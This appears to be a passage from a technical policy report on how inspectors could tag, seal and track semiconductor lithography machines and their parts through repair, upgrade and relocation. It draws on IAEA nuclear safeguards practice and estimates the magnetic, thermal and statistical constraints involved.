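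The same trade moves parts between machines for ordinary commercial reasons. According to Powers, ASML buys back outdated models and reuses their modules in newer ones, and some customers repair old machines with refurbished parts. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a reuse rate of 90 per cent for parts returned from customers and factories. An inspector could therefore find a genuine tagged part in the wrong scanner even if no one had cheated. Only a record of where the part had been would distinguish legitimate reuse from cheating.

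Relocation can combine several of these events. ASML offers to refurbish or upgrade a machine as part of moving it, so a scanner could leave one plant and arrive at another with different stages, a new source and a cleaned frame. If inspectors had tagged only the frame, and a cleaning solvent had clouded the tag, they would have little evidence linking the scanner that arrived to the one that left.

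### Machines the host built itself

Nearly all these service figures come from ASML and its suppliers, which have improved their machines for decades. A domestically built scanner is likely to need more work, at least at first. WikiChip Fuse reports that ASML's droplet generator lasted only about 100 hours in 2014, a tenth of its lifetime five years later. If the EUV prototype in Shenzhen is at a similar stage, its engineers may open it every few days and replace whole assemblies as they redesign it. A seal on such a machine would be open much of the time, so an inspector might do better to identify the mirrors individually.

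ASML says it fulfils more than 99 per cent of requests for parts within 24 hours. A host without such a supplier has more reason to take parts from one scanner to keep another running, so tagged parts would change machines more often. But scarcity could also help inspectors. If the host can make only a few good sets of optics, it will keep them in use for as long as possible, which makes the optics an even better choice for the part that carries the scanner's identity.

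Imported machines in the same country may not match the supplier's records either. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports that some older deep-ultraviolet scanners in China have received upgrades through the grey market. ASML's list would then show the machine as it left the factory, and the inspector might find a different stage or lens. Before applying the first tag, the inspectorate should compare the supplier's numbers with the parts and note any differences.

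On a home-built machine, the host also designs the frame that the inspector tags. It could put the most convenient tagging spot on a bolt-on plate, or build the frame from sections that separate without damage. Inspectors should ask for drawings, choose the spot themselves, and check with ultrasound that the metal continues into the main structure. A host that wants to protect its design may refuse to provide complete drawings. It could instead show inspectors the frame before assembly, when they can see the joints and the machine contains few other secrets.

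## Tagging an electron-beam system

The column of an electron-beam system is an upright metal tube that produces electrons, focuses them and steers them across a wafer or mask. It does the job of a scanner's projection optics and is the best part to tag to identify the machine. But engineers can lift it off for repair, so inspectors should also tag the heavy chamber beneath it and run a seal between the two. These placements are inferences from how makers and laboratories describe their machines.

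Research machines are far too slow to replace a scanner. Purdue University's *JEOL JBX-8100FS E-Beam Writer* lists a maximum beam current of 100 nanoamperes. At that current and a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, exposing half of one 150-millimetre wafer would take about a day, and a chip needs many layers. Masks are a bigger concern, because a scanner can use the same mask for thousands of wafers. Exposing half of a full-size mask pattern (100 by 130 millimetres) at the same current and dose would take about 18 hours. The University of Pennsylvania's *EBPG 5200+ Standard Operating Procedure* (2024) lists a holder for 6-inch masks, so a research machine could supply masks to a hidden scanner, though the masks might not be accurate enough for the most advanced chips.

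### A research writer and a mask writer

Purdue's machine comes from the Japanese company JEOL and writes with a single beam. At the top of the column, an electron gun heats a coated tungsten tip until it emits electrons, then accelerates them with 100,000 volts. Lenses focus them to a spot as small as 1.8 nanometres across. A blanker switches the beam off by pushing it sideways onto a metal plate. *E-beam Lithography Lecture* (Greibe, 2015) shows these parts on a related JEOL model, which steers the beam with one set of deflectors that covers a field a millimetre wide and a faster set that covers 4-micrometre squares inside it.

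When the beam has filled one field, a stage in the vacuum chamber below moves the wafer to the next. A laser measures the stage's position in steps of 0.6 nanometres. Wafers enter through a load lock, a small compartment that engineers can open without letting air into the chamber. On the University of Pennsylvania's machine, made by Raith, the column and chamber stand on a base called a plinth.

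The machine rests on vibration-absorbing mounts, often made by another company. Daeil Systems' *Korea Institute of Science and Technology JEOL JBX-A9 E-Beam Lithography DVIA-P4000* (2026) gives a serial number for the vibration platform under a JEOL electron-beam writer. An inspector who copied the most convenient nameplate could record the platform's serial number instead of the writer's.

A multi-beam mask writer also starts with one electron source, but a plate with a grid of 512 by 512 holes splits the beam into 262,144 narrow ones. Behind the plate, a chip with electrodes at every hole can switch off each beam by pushing it aside. Lenses then shrink the grid by a factor of 200. Klein and Platzgummer (2016) report in *MBMW-101* that each beam is 20 nanometres wide at the mask. Their employer, the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication, built the first such machine for production. *Electron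 Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) describes multi-beam writers as replacing the older single-beam and shaped-beam types.

Even this commercial machine has two makers. According to IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL Partner to Provide World’s First Production Multi-Beam Mask Writer*, IMS makes the part that produces the beams, and JEOL supplies the platform and stage. A separate rack holds the high-voltage supply, the control system and the data path (the electronics that control when each beam switches on).

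### Parts that wear out

The electron source needs regular replacement. Purdue replaces its source about every two years. Jing Guo of Rice University wrote in a mailing-list exchange with Mondol (2025) that the maker of Rice's Elionix machine replaces the gun every year. In a multi-beam writer, the plate and chip that divide the beam also wear out. IMS claims they last more than two and a half years on average, and some have lasted more than five and a half.

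| Part | Typical replacement or repair | Could it be the identity-bearing part? |
|---|---|---|
| Electron source | Every one or two years | No |
| Column body and lenses | Repair or overhaul when needed | Yes, the best candidate |
| Multi-beam plate and chip | Every few years | No, but worth tracking as spare parts |
| Deflectors and blanker | Repair with the column | No |
| Stage | Repair or upgrade when needed | No |
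| Chamber | Rarely | Only in part, because the column can leave it |
| Vibration mount | Independently of the writer | No |
| Control electronics | Upgrades and obsolete parts | No |

The entries without a published interval are inferred from the layout. The plate and chip are worth tracking because few companies can make them and a hidden mask writer would need new ones every few years. If the supplier reported each delivery, inspectors could compare the number of deliveries with the number of declared machines.

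### Column or chamber

The column sets the energy, current and sharpness of the beam, so it largely determines how fine a pattern the machine can write. The chamber mainly limits the size of the wafer. If inspectors tagged only the chamber, the host could replace a poor column with a good one and the tag would stay valid.

The model name doesn't solve this problem, because versions of the same model can differ in performance. Purdue's JBX-8100FS works at 100 kilovolts and switches its beam up to 125 million times a second. The University of Southampton's *Electron beam lithography facility* lists a later version of the same model that works at up to 200 kilovolts and switches its beam up to 200 million times a second. The plinth is even less reliable for identification. Raith's *High-resolution lithography with automation, throughput, and reliability* describes two models that use the same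 plinth, though only the larger can write on a full 200-millimetre wafer.

Still, a column needs a suitable platform to write full masks. IMS's 2012 trial machine had essentially the same column as the later production model, but its platform had a simple test stage and it could write only small test areas. The 2014 version, on JEOL's platform, could write full masks. An inspector who finds a spare column in a storeroom shouldn't count it as a working writer, but should put it on the list, because the host could mount it on another platform.

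### How much a tag would disturb the beam

The reflective particle tag contains flakes of hematite, which is weakly magnetic, and magnetic fields bend electron beams. The tag considered for a scanner, 5 centimetres square, would contain about 4.5 grams of flakes. Fully magnetised hematite has a magnetic moment of about 0.4 ampere-square metres per kilogram, so the tag's moment *m* could not exceed about 0.0018 ampere-square metres. In the direction where it is strongest, the field at a distance *r* in metres is

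*B* = 2 × 10⁻⁷ *m* / *r*³

in teslas. The table gives the result in nanoteslas. Natural ore can also contain magnetite, which is more than 200 times as magnetic, so the last column assumes that it makes up 1 per cent of the flakes. Both columns are estimates of the worst case, in which every flake is magnetised in the same direction. In a real tag, most of the flakes' fields would probably cancel out.

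| Distance from tag to beam | Pure hematite | With 1 per cent magnetite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 360 nT | 1,200 nT |
| 30 cm | 13 nT | 44 nT |
| 50 cm | 3 nT | 9 nT |
| 1 m | 0.4 nT | 1.2 nT |

ZEISS requires that the magnetic field at chamber height drift by no more than 50 nanoteslas in five minutes for one of its electron microscopes. At 30 centimetres, either tag's whole field would be within that limit even if it appeared at once. Montoya writes that makers of the most sensitive beam microscopes allow variations of only 20 nanoteslas. If its flakes are impure, the tag should be about 50 centimetres from the beam to stay within that limit.

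These limits are for microscopes, so a lithography machine may need stricter ones. A steady field of 13 nanoteslas would shift a 100-kilovolt beam by about 10 nanometres over an unshielded path of 4 centimetres. Purdue's machine has a drift limit of 10 nanometres an hour in its high-resolution mode, so an intermittent shift of that size would matter.

However, a fixed tag produces a nearly constant field, and calibration can correct for a constant shift. Purdue's staff recalibrate their machine every one to three weeks. According to a microscope manual on ManualsOnline, the limit for sudden changes is 160 to 820 nanoteslas, depending on direction and settings, but a steady field of several tens of microteslas is harmless. That is more than a thousand times the field of the pure hematite tag at 30 centimetres.

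The inspector's equipment is more likely to cause trouble because it moves. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Site preparation service* lists furniture and metal doors among the sources of changing fields. Inspectors should therefore read tags between writing jobs and bring a reader containing as little steel as possible. Limiting the steel also makes the inspection safer. The Münster Nanofabrication Facility's *Safety Instruction Electron Beam Lithography System Raith EBPG 5150* (2021) warns that the machine's own magnetic fields can attract tools and injure people.

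Some laboratories also actively cancel outside fields, as UCF's *CREOL E-Beam Lithography* describes for a Raith machine. A sensor measures the field, and coils oppose any change. A tag right beside the sensor could make the system correct for the tag's field, which is much weaker at the beam, so the tag should be well away from the sensor.

A tag without iron would avoid most of these problems. Aluminised plastic flakes are the obvious substitute, though they would make the tag easier to copy.

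### Heat, vacuum and electrical noise

Resin tags should not go on the upper column. The electron source works in an ultra-high vacuum, and after opening the gun, engineers bake the metal to drive off water and gas. These bake-outs commonly exceed 100 °C and last hours or days, while the resin historically used in the tags begins to soften at about 50 °C. An ultrasonic fingerprint should survive, because these temperatures are far too low to rearrange the grains in steel or aluminium, but the inspector has to wait for the metal to cool to its usual temperature before measuring it.

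No adhesive is suitable for use inside the machine. Vapour from the resin could spoil the vacuum, and the beam could turn the vapour into a carbon film that collects charge and deflects the beam. The University of Pennsylvania bans materials that give off gas, including tape and silver paste, from its machine. PSI, a Swiss research institute, allows only wafers and samples compatible with ultra-high vacuum.

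Ultrasonic gel is safer because it stays outside and the inspector wipes it off. It should still not go on a flange, where two vacuum parts meet. Gel that seeps into the joint or the bolt holes could reach the vacuum the next time engineers open the joint. It could also temporarily block a tiny leak and hide it from a leak test. A thick wall is a better place for the reading, also because a flange is often a separate, replaceable part.

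Battery-powered seals also produce a changing magnetic field. The IAEA's optical seal sends a pulse of light about eight times a second. If each pulse drew 0.1 amperes around a circuit enclosing 10 square centimetres, the field would, by the same formula, be about 20 nanoteslas at 10 centimetres and 0.7 nanoteslas at 30 centimetres. ZEISS allows just under 100 nanoteslas peak to peak between 10 and 1,000 hertz, a range that would include much of the energy in such short pulses. The current and circuit size are assumptions, so an inspectorate would have to measure the field from a real seal.

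Putting the seal's body on a wall a metre or more away could avoid nearly all of this noise. Only the optical fibre would then touch the machine, and glass carries no current. Connecting a data cable could still cause interference. JC Nabity's *Line Frequency Noise* recommends checking for ground loops, which are unwanted currents between pieces of equipment that are earthed in different places. An inspector should connect the cable only when the machine isn't writing.

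### Where to put each device

Every permanent device should stay outside the magnetic shielding around the column, because the shielding would not weaken the field that a device inside it produces at the beam.

| Place | Device | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower corner of the chamber's outer wall | Reflective particle tag | Probably 50 cm or more from the beam, away from bake-out, and stays when the column leaves |
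| Thick metal of the column body, below the gun | Ultrasonic reading | Identifies the part that forms the beam and leaves nothing behind |
| Joint between column and chamber | Fibre loop, with the seal's body on a wall | Shows whether anyone has separated them, without adding metal near the beam |
| Frame of the control rack | Small reflective particle tag | Far from the beam, and helps inspectors notice a new rack |

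The shielding may cover the spot on the column that inspectors need to reach. If so, they could take their reading when engineers remove the shielding to change the source. Inspectors should not attach anything to the shield itself, because a tag there would identify only a cover, and bending or knocking the soft magnetic alloys used for shielding can make them less effective.

The fibre loop is easier to fit on an electron-beam system than on a scanner. A scanner's lens hangs from a frame that floats on air mounts, but the column and chamber of an electron-beam system form one rigid structure. The fibre can therefore be tight between the column and chamber, and needs slack only between the machine and the wall. It should pass through the chamber and the main body of the column, not removable brackets.

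Installing the tag would disturb the machine more than reading the tag would. PSI keeps the room housing its electron-beam writer within 0.1 °C of 21 °C, and people and a curing lamp would warm the air. Inspectors should therefore tag the machine during installation or annual maintenance. The tag may then have to last for decades. Chalmers' *EBL*, for example, lists a JEOL machine that the Swedish university accepted in 2002.

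### Three kinds of service

A source change should leave all four identifiers usable. The gun is at the top of the column, so engineers can replace it without touching the chamber or the joint below. The tags on the chamber and rack stay valid, the ultrasonic spot survives the bake-out, and the loop can stay closed if the inspector attached it below the gun. At Rice, the annual exchange takes about two weeks and accounted for almost all of the machine's downtime over six years. Raith's *Dr. Lothar Hahn*, a customer's account of another machine, also describes annual maintenance, with minor faults repaired remotely.

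This regular schedule gives the system a big advantage over extreme ultraviolet scanners, whose light sources need attention every few weeks or months. Inspectors could visit during the annual service, and the host would have to explain any other time the seal recorded the column coming off. Some unscheduled openings would still be innocent. Guo had heard of an institute whose machine of the same kind suffered several major failures in its first six months because of user mistakes.

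A column overhaul disrupts the tags much more. Engineers have to open the loop, and the chamber's tag stays behind. Only the ultrasonic fingerprint travels with the column, and it should still match unless the workshop machines the surface or replaces the outer body. But even a matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the lenses inside were the same. Musters (2020), in a thesis with a supervisor from Raith, reports that the manufacturer tries to improve the column with each version, so a column could return from the workshop better than it left. The record should therefore include the beam's energy, maximum current and spot size before and after the overhaul.

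An electronics upgrade can greatly increase a machine's output while disturbing only the tag on the rack. In 2016 IMS raised the data rate of three mask writers, two of them already at customers' sites, from 12 to 120 gigabits per second. The time to write a full-size mask fell from just under 15 hours to under 10, so each machine could write about 50% more masks. An estimate of output based on the old record would then have been too low, as with a scanner upgrade.

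Inspectors could check for such an upgrade by timing how long the machine takes to write a test mask. Klein and Platzgummer report that writing time does not depend on the pattern's complexity, so any agreed full-size pattern would do. A time shorter than the record allows would reveal the upgrade, but a long one would prove little because the host could have slowed the machine deliberately.

### Converted microscopes and laboratory-built machines

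An electron microscope already has a source, a column, a chamber and a stage, so a laboratory that wants to write patterns with it mainly needs to add a pattern generator (electronics that steer the beam along a design) and a blanker. Leiden University's *E-beam lithography* describes its Raith machine as essentially a microscope with such additions. NNCI, a US network of university facilities, lists a Zeiss microscope in Nebraska with a Raith pattern generator. According to INFLIBNET's *Electron Beam Lithography (EBL)*, the accessories cost about $100,000, and converted microscopes can draw lines about 10 nanometres wide.

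A tag cannot show whether the microscope is also a lithography machine, because the host could unplug the pattern generator before an inspection and reconnect it afterwards. The microscope is also much easier to move than a scanner. ManualsOnline's *Installation Conditions* lists the main unit of one model at about 600 kilograms. If an agreement counted every convertible microscope, inspectors would have to tag ordinary equipment in universities, hospitals and factories.

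An electron microscope with a beam of 10 nanoamperes could in principle expose half of a full-size mask in about a week, so low speed is not a safe reason to exclude all electron microscopes. Accuracy would be a better dividing line than speed. An ordinary microscope stage has no laser to measure its position, so the fields that make up a large mask would not line up closely enough for advanced chips. An agreement could count only machines that have both a fast blanker and a laser-measured stage. Inspectors would then look for those parts, whatever the maker calls the machine.

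Laboratory-built machines raise a different problem because their parts may never have belonged to one product. *100 kV thermal field emission electron beam lithography tool* describes a column that IBM researchers designed and built for a machine that wrote X-ray masks. A host could likewise combine its own column with a chamber, stage and pattern generator from different companies. Every part might have a genuine serial number, but none of these numbers would identify the whole machine.

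Counting columns would settle most disputes over how many electron-beam systems a laboratory has. A laboratory with three columns and two chambers can run only two single-column machines at once, but the third column could be fitted to an undeclared chamber elsewhere. The inspectorate should therefore list all three columns and record which chamber, stage and electronics each one works with. It should also keep columns from scrapped machines on the list. HKUST's *New Equipment and Process Capabilities* cites obsolete parts as a cause of the long stoppages that led the Hong Kong university to replace its JEOL writer. The old writer's column could be a valuable spare for the owner of another machine of that age.

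## Keeping a tool's identity through repair, upgrade and relocation

Any part that inspectors tag on a lithography machine may eventually need replacing, so a single tag cannot identify the machine permanently. Tagging several parts solves much of this problem, because when engineers replace one, the others still identify the machine. Inspectors also have to track the removed parts, or the host could use them to build an undeclared machine.

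The steps described here are inferred from the closest models, which are the IAEA's practices and its advisers' proposals for nuclear plants.

### Linking several tags to one tool

A linked set is a record of the tagged parts that inspectors found joined in one machine on a given date. For scanner 3, it might contain a reflective particle tag on the base frame, ultrasonic readings of the lens mount and the wafer stage, and photographs showing where each one is. START similarly paired the number on a missile with the number on its canister, but the host supplied both numbers.

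The IAEA prepares an essential equipment list for each nuclear plant, and several of its criteria would help inspectors choose which parts of a scanner to tag. These include whether the plant's main process depends on the item, whether the owner would find it hard to buy another, and whether the item would be hard to modify or reinstall. A projection lens meets all three. The base frame meets fewer, but engineers rarely remove it when they change the lens. If inspectors tag both, at least one tagged part should still be there at the next inspection.

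### A planned replacement

If the host wants to replace scanner 3's lens on 4 May, the work could go as follows:

1. The host gives notice of the date and the reason, where the new lens comes from and where the old one will go. As with Iraq's movement notices, the work can go ahead if the inspectorate has not objected by a fixed deadline.
2. Before anyone opens the machine, an inspector checks the seal and reads every identifier within reach.
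3. Engineers open the seal and lift out the lens while the inspector watches. The inspector then reads the lens mount to confirm that this is the lens on record.
4. The inspector takes a reference reading of the new lens before it goes in, and compares it with the readings of every other lens on the inspectorate's list. A match would show that the "new" lens came from another declared scanner.
5. Once the engineers have installed the lens, the inspector confirms that it is the one just recorded, reads the frame and stage again, and closes a new seal.
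6. The old lens goes into a sealed store, back to its supplier or to supervised destruction.
7. The inspectorate adds the change to the record without deleting the earlier entry. Anyone can then see that frame 3 held one lens until 4 May and another afterwards.

Inspectors have reason to read every tag before a repair, even if the job affects only one part. If they find a clouded tag on the frame only after the repair, nobody can tell whether the damage happened that day or months earlier. The IAEA similarly checks changes to a nuclear plant before, during or immediately after the work, depending on what the owner is changing.

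While the owner of one spent-fuel store was adding storage ponds, with fuel still in the old ones, a crane blocked a surveillance camera's view. Inspectors had to examine the building and compare its dimensions with the drawings to confirm that nobody had changed the routes by which fuel could leave. The IAEA had also asked the operator to explain to its subcontractors why the safeguards measures mattered. A hoist lifting a chipmaking tool's lens could also block a camera, and the engineers working around the tags may be the toolmaker's staff, who have never dealt with the inspectorate.

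The host is most likely to resist giving up control of the old lens, which may be worth repairing. An imported lens could go back to its supplier in a sealed crate, and the supplier could confirm its arrival. A lens the host made itself has no outside supplier, so it should stay in a sealed store until the host needs it again or destroys it in front of an inspector. The IAEA has a comparable rule for whole plants, which it does not treat as decommissioned until the owner has removed or disabled everything on the essential equipment list.

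Control of the old part matters even more after an upgrade than after a repair. A part removed during a repair is usually faulty, but one removed during an upgrade probably still works, so it would be more useful to a host trying to build an undeclared machine.

### An emergency with no inspector present

A lens can also fail when the nearest inspector is a day's travel away. At a cautious estimate of €1,000 a minute for a stopped scanner, a 24-hour wait would cost the host €1.44 million. Few hosts would accept that, so an agreement should let engineers start at once, provided they notify the inspectorate before opening the seal, film the work, leave the other tagged parts alone, and keep the old lens in a crate at the plant until an inspector arrives.

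The inspector would then read the old lens as well as the scanner. If the old lens and the scanner's frame and stage all match their reference readings, the rest of scanner 3 is still in place and the old lens is not printing chips somewhere else. The inspector can then record the new lens and close the seal. If the host has already thrown the old lens away, the inspector has only the host's claim that it failed, and should list it as missing.

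### Who should open and close the seals

The simplest way to avoid such gaps is to station an inspector at the plant. Keeping one on duty at all hours takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, so ten plants would need about 50 inspectors. By comparison, the IAEA regularly sends out a core group of only about 275 inspectors to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. One on-call inspector living near each plant would cost much less and could still attend most lens changes.

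Alternatively, the host's engineers could handle the seals themselves while instruments record what they do. The most ambitious plans for this are for Sweden's spent nuclear fuel repository. One plant would pack the fuel in canisters, which would travel in sealed casks to the repository, several hundred metres underground. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) estimates that staff would have to seal and unseal casks about once a day for several decades. The IAEA would struggle to send an inspector each time. Its practice was to let operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both, so an inspector would still have to be stationed permanently at one of the two sites.

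Finch, Chernikova and colleagues argue in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* that operators will "almost certainly" need to handle seals at both ends, and that the casks may need two independent seals. A host that repaired a scanner alone would also have to open and reclose the seal, which goes beyond the practice Sandia described. These studies show why operators might need to handle seals themselves, but they are not evidence that the arrangement works against a host that wants to cheat.

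If something goes wrong with a scanner's seal, inspectors can return and read the tagged parts, provided the host has kept them. With buried fuel, however, inspectors cannot go back to check that it is still in the repository, as Fritzell (2008) explains in *Concerns when designing a safeguards approach for the back-end*. A mistake with a cask's seal might therefore be permanent.

Walford, Sonnier and colleagues (1990) examined how an operator might abuse this freedom with casks of nuclear material. Staff could place an identical-looking cask in front of the surveillance camera and pretend to unseal it, while colleagues removed the seal from the real cask out of view and quickly slipped it into the scene. Engineers in a chip plant could similarly crate a worn-out lens in front of the camera while others took the good one out by another door.

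Walford and colleagues proposed connecting the electronic seal to the camera just before removal, so that the picture would show the seal's identity, the time and the moment it opened. Only a seal within the camera's view should be able to connect. Walford, Drayer and Sonnier report in *Some implications of the application or removal of agency seals* that a joint project had demonstrated such a connection. As a backup, the inspector could attach another seal to the cask purely as an identifier, which the staff would never need to touch.

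On a scanner, the ultrasonic reading of the lens mount would be that identifier. A camera can't check it, so the host would still have to keep the old lens for the inspector. Walford and colleagues also wanted an inspector to verify any seal the operator had applied before anyone removed it. The host of a scanner could therefore apply a seal after an emergency but could not remove it until an inspector had checked it. That would be reasonable for optics that engineers seldom touch, but hard to follow on an experimental machine that they open every few days.

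Fiarman (1987), in *The NINO Cask-Loading Safeguards System*, doubted that recording the sealing on camera would be credible enough. Inspectors had mostly used surveillance pictures to spot large casks entering or leaving, but now they would have to see whether someone had correctly attached the right seal. Video has improved greatly since 1987, but a lens change on a chipmaking tool may take many hours, with people and lifting equipment blocking the camera's view. Fiarman proposed an automatic system of lasers and radiation sensors instead. He admitted it would be more intrusive and more likely to fail, and advised using an inspector if there were enough resources.

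A third option is to let the host make repairs without recording them and rely on the surviving tags at the next inspection. This is cheap and reveals the least about the plant. It can confirm that a scanner still has its old frame, but not what happened to a lens the host removed. It works best as a backup if the camera or electronic seal fails.

A sensible arrangement would have an inspector attend planned lens changes and overhauls, and let the host handle the seals in emergencies. The surviving tags would provide a check in both cases. The engineers would need practice with the seals, because a badly attached seal could look like tampering. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Device* course gives the laboratory's own staff hands-on practice in applying and removing seals.

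### Downtime, trade secrets and gaps

Besides the cost of waiting, the host would object to exposing technical secrets. Repair records for a home-built scanner could show a rival which parts the engineers have not yet mastered, and film of an open machine would be worse. The IAEA partly solves this problem at nuclear plants, where it may leave sensitive photographs on site under its own seal. A chip plant could store repair footage the same way, and inspectors would watch it there without taking a copy.

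The inspectorate worries about gaps in the record, so a camera has to keep working for as long as the inspectors are away. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) gives three months as an example and adds that inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data.

An electronic seal can make a gap less damaging by recording when it was opened. Walford and colleagues note that knowing when something went wrong may limit the follow-up to a few local inventories. If the seal on scanner 3 was open for only six hours, any substitute lens must have been at the plant during those hours, so inspectors could start with the other scanners and the spare-parts store. If inspectors knew only that a passive seal had broken at some point during the year, the lens could have come from anywhere.

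The two sides should agree in advance on what happens if a camera or seal fails. Walford and colleagues point out that faults can result from accidents, deliberate acts or, more rarely, an inspector's mistakes. A host would be foolish to accept the equipment if every failure counted as cheating, but if no failure did, a host that wanted to cheat would break the camera first.

### How often all the tags would disappear

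A linked set can make it much less likely that every identifying part is replaced between inspections. Suppose the chance of replacement in that time is 0.30 for the wafer stage, 0.10 for the lens and 0.05 for the base frame. If replacements are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

| Tagged parts replaced | Chance for one scanner | Expected number among 200 |
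|---|---|---|
| None | 59.85% | 119.7 |
| One | 35.45% | 70.9 |
| Two | 4.55% | 9.1 |
| All three | 0.15% | 0.3 |

About 80 scanners would have at least one new part, but inspectors would find a scanner with no surviving tagged part only about once in three rounds. Inspecting twice as often would cut the yearly risk of a scanner losing all three tagged parts by nearly three-quarters, if replacements happen at a steady rate and inspectors tag the new parts each time.

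These figures depend heavily on the assumption that engineers replace the three parts independently, but an overhaul can replace all three together. If one scanner in a hundred has such an overhaul between inspections, and each part's overall chance of replacement stays the same, about 1.1 per cent of scanners lose all three, or 2.2 machines in a fleet of 200. That is seven times as many as before. In the worst case, engineers replace the lens and stage every time they replace a frame, and 5 per cent of scanners, or ten machines, lose all three.

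The risk is higher if a host wants to hide a scanner, because the host chooses when to replace parts. It could pick its best machine, replace all three parts the week after an inspection, and move the originals to an undeclared building. The chance for that machine would then be 100 per cent, whatever the fleet average.

An agreement could deal with both problems by forbidding the host to replace a scanner's last surviving tagged part unless an inspector is watching. The host could replace the stage and the lens on its own, but would then have to wait for an inspector before replacing the frame. If the host obeys, every scanner will have either a tagged part from the last inspection or an inspector's record of the last one being replaced. A scanner with neither would be evidence of a violation, and the host couldn't explain it as bad luck. The rule would also take little effort to apply.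 In the example with overhauls, inspectors would attend about two jobs per round, most planned well ahead.

But this rule would still let the host keep a cheap frame and take away a valuable lens. The agreement should require an inspector to be present at every planned lens change and to inspect the old lens after every emergency change. If 10 per cent of 200 scanners had a lens replaced each round, inspectors would have about 20 changes to check per round.

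### Moving a scanner to another plant

Relocation is easier to control than an emergency repair because the host plans it in advance. Inspectors would read the whole linked set before engineers take the scanner apart. They would then seal the crates that hold the tagged parts and read everything again at the new plant. An inspector who saw scanner 3 leave the first plant would also know that any tool later identified there as scanner 3 was false.

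The seals on the crates would not reveal a hole cut elsewhere in a crate. *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent-Fuel Transportation Casks* (Smartt, 2018) notes this weakness even in spent-fuel casks. It hardly matters for the lens and frame, because inspectors can read their tags again on arrival. For parts without tags, inspectors may have only the seal to rely on, so the most valuable of these should travel in a container that inspectors can check on all sides.

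### Damaged, missing and mismatched tags

Most failed readings will have nothing to do with cheating. In Sandia's 2010 trials of a particle-tag reader, 14 per cent of attempts produced no result. Inspectors checking three identifiers on each of 200 scanners would need 600 readings per round. At Sandia's failure rate, 84 identifiers would be unread after the first attempt, about 12 after a second and two after a third. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that failures are independent, whereas a label too scratched to read will fail every time. Inspectors should therefore look for a cause before trying again, and should treat a failed reading as no result, not as evidence against the host.

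An agreement needs separate rules for damaged, missing and mismatched tags. A damaged tag still partly matches its reference reading. A missing tag is no longer at its recorded position. A mismatched tag is intact and gives a clear reading, but of the wrong pattern.

| Outcome | Signs of an accident | Signs of a substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Cleaning records explain it, or nearby machines have similar damage | Straight cuts, fresh resin, or a genuine fragment set in new material |
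| Missing | Fragments and traces of resin at the recorded spot; the other linked parts match | Clean metal or new paint at the spot; the tag turns up on another machine |
| Mismatched | The pattern belongs to another machine that inspectors tagged on the same day, which suggests a mix-up in the records | Repeated readings agree with one another but match nothing on record |

None of these signs is conclusive, because a careful host could plant convincing fragments and an innocent cleaner could wipe real ones away. Inspectors should compare the damage with the seal's record and count the damaged tags. A scratched tag on a scanner whose seal has stayed closed is probably an accident, but the same scratch after an undeclared opening would justify a full check. If each of a scanner's three tags has a 1 per cent chance of accidental damage, and the accidents are unrelated, all three would be damaged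 in one case in a million. A flood or a careless overhaul could damage all three at once, but it would leave plenty of other evidence.

If a tag is damaged but the other linked parts match, the inspector can put a new tag beside it and keep the scanner's old number. The damaged tag should stay in place so that a laboratory can examine it. If a tag is missing, the inspectorate should cancel it at once so that nobody can use it to make another machine look legitimate.

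If none of the linked parts matches, the scanner should receive a new number, and the old number should stay on the list as a missing machine. Letting the scanner keep the old number would legitimise a substitute. With the new number, a host already at a limit of ten scanners would be counted as having eleven, even if an accident caused the mismatch. The host should therefore have a fixed period to produce the old parts, or other evidence of what happened to them, before the inspectorate reports a violation.

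Inspectors could test these rules on a retired scanner before relying on them. One team would damage some tags the way a careless engineer might and forge or move others, and another team would try to tell the damaged tags from the forged or moved ones. Sandia National Laboratories' *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* (2016) describes a similar arms control exercise planned by the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden. It was meant to be realistic and repeatable, with inspectors working in representative buildings and harmless objects replacing the weapons.
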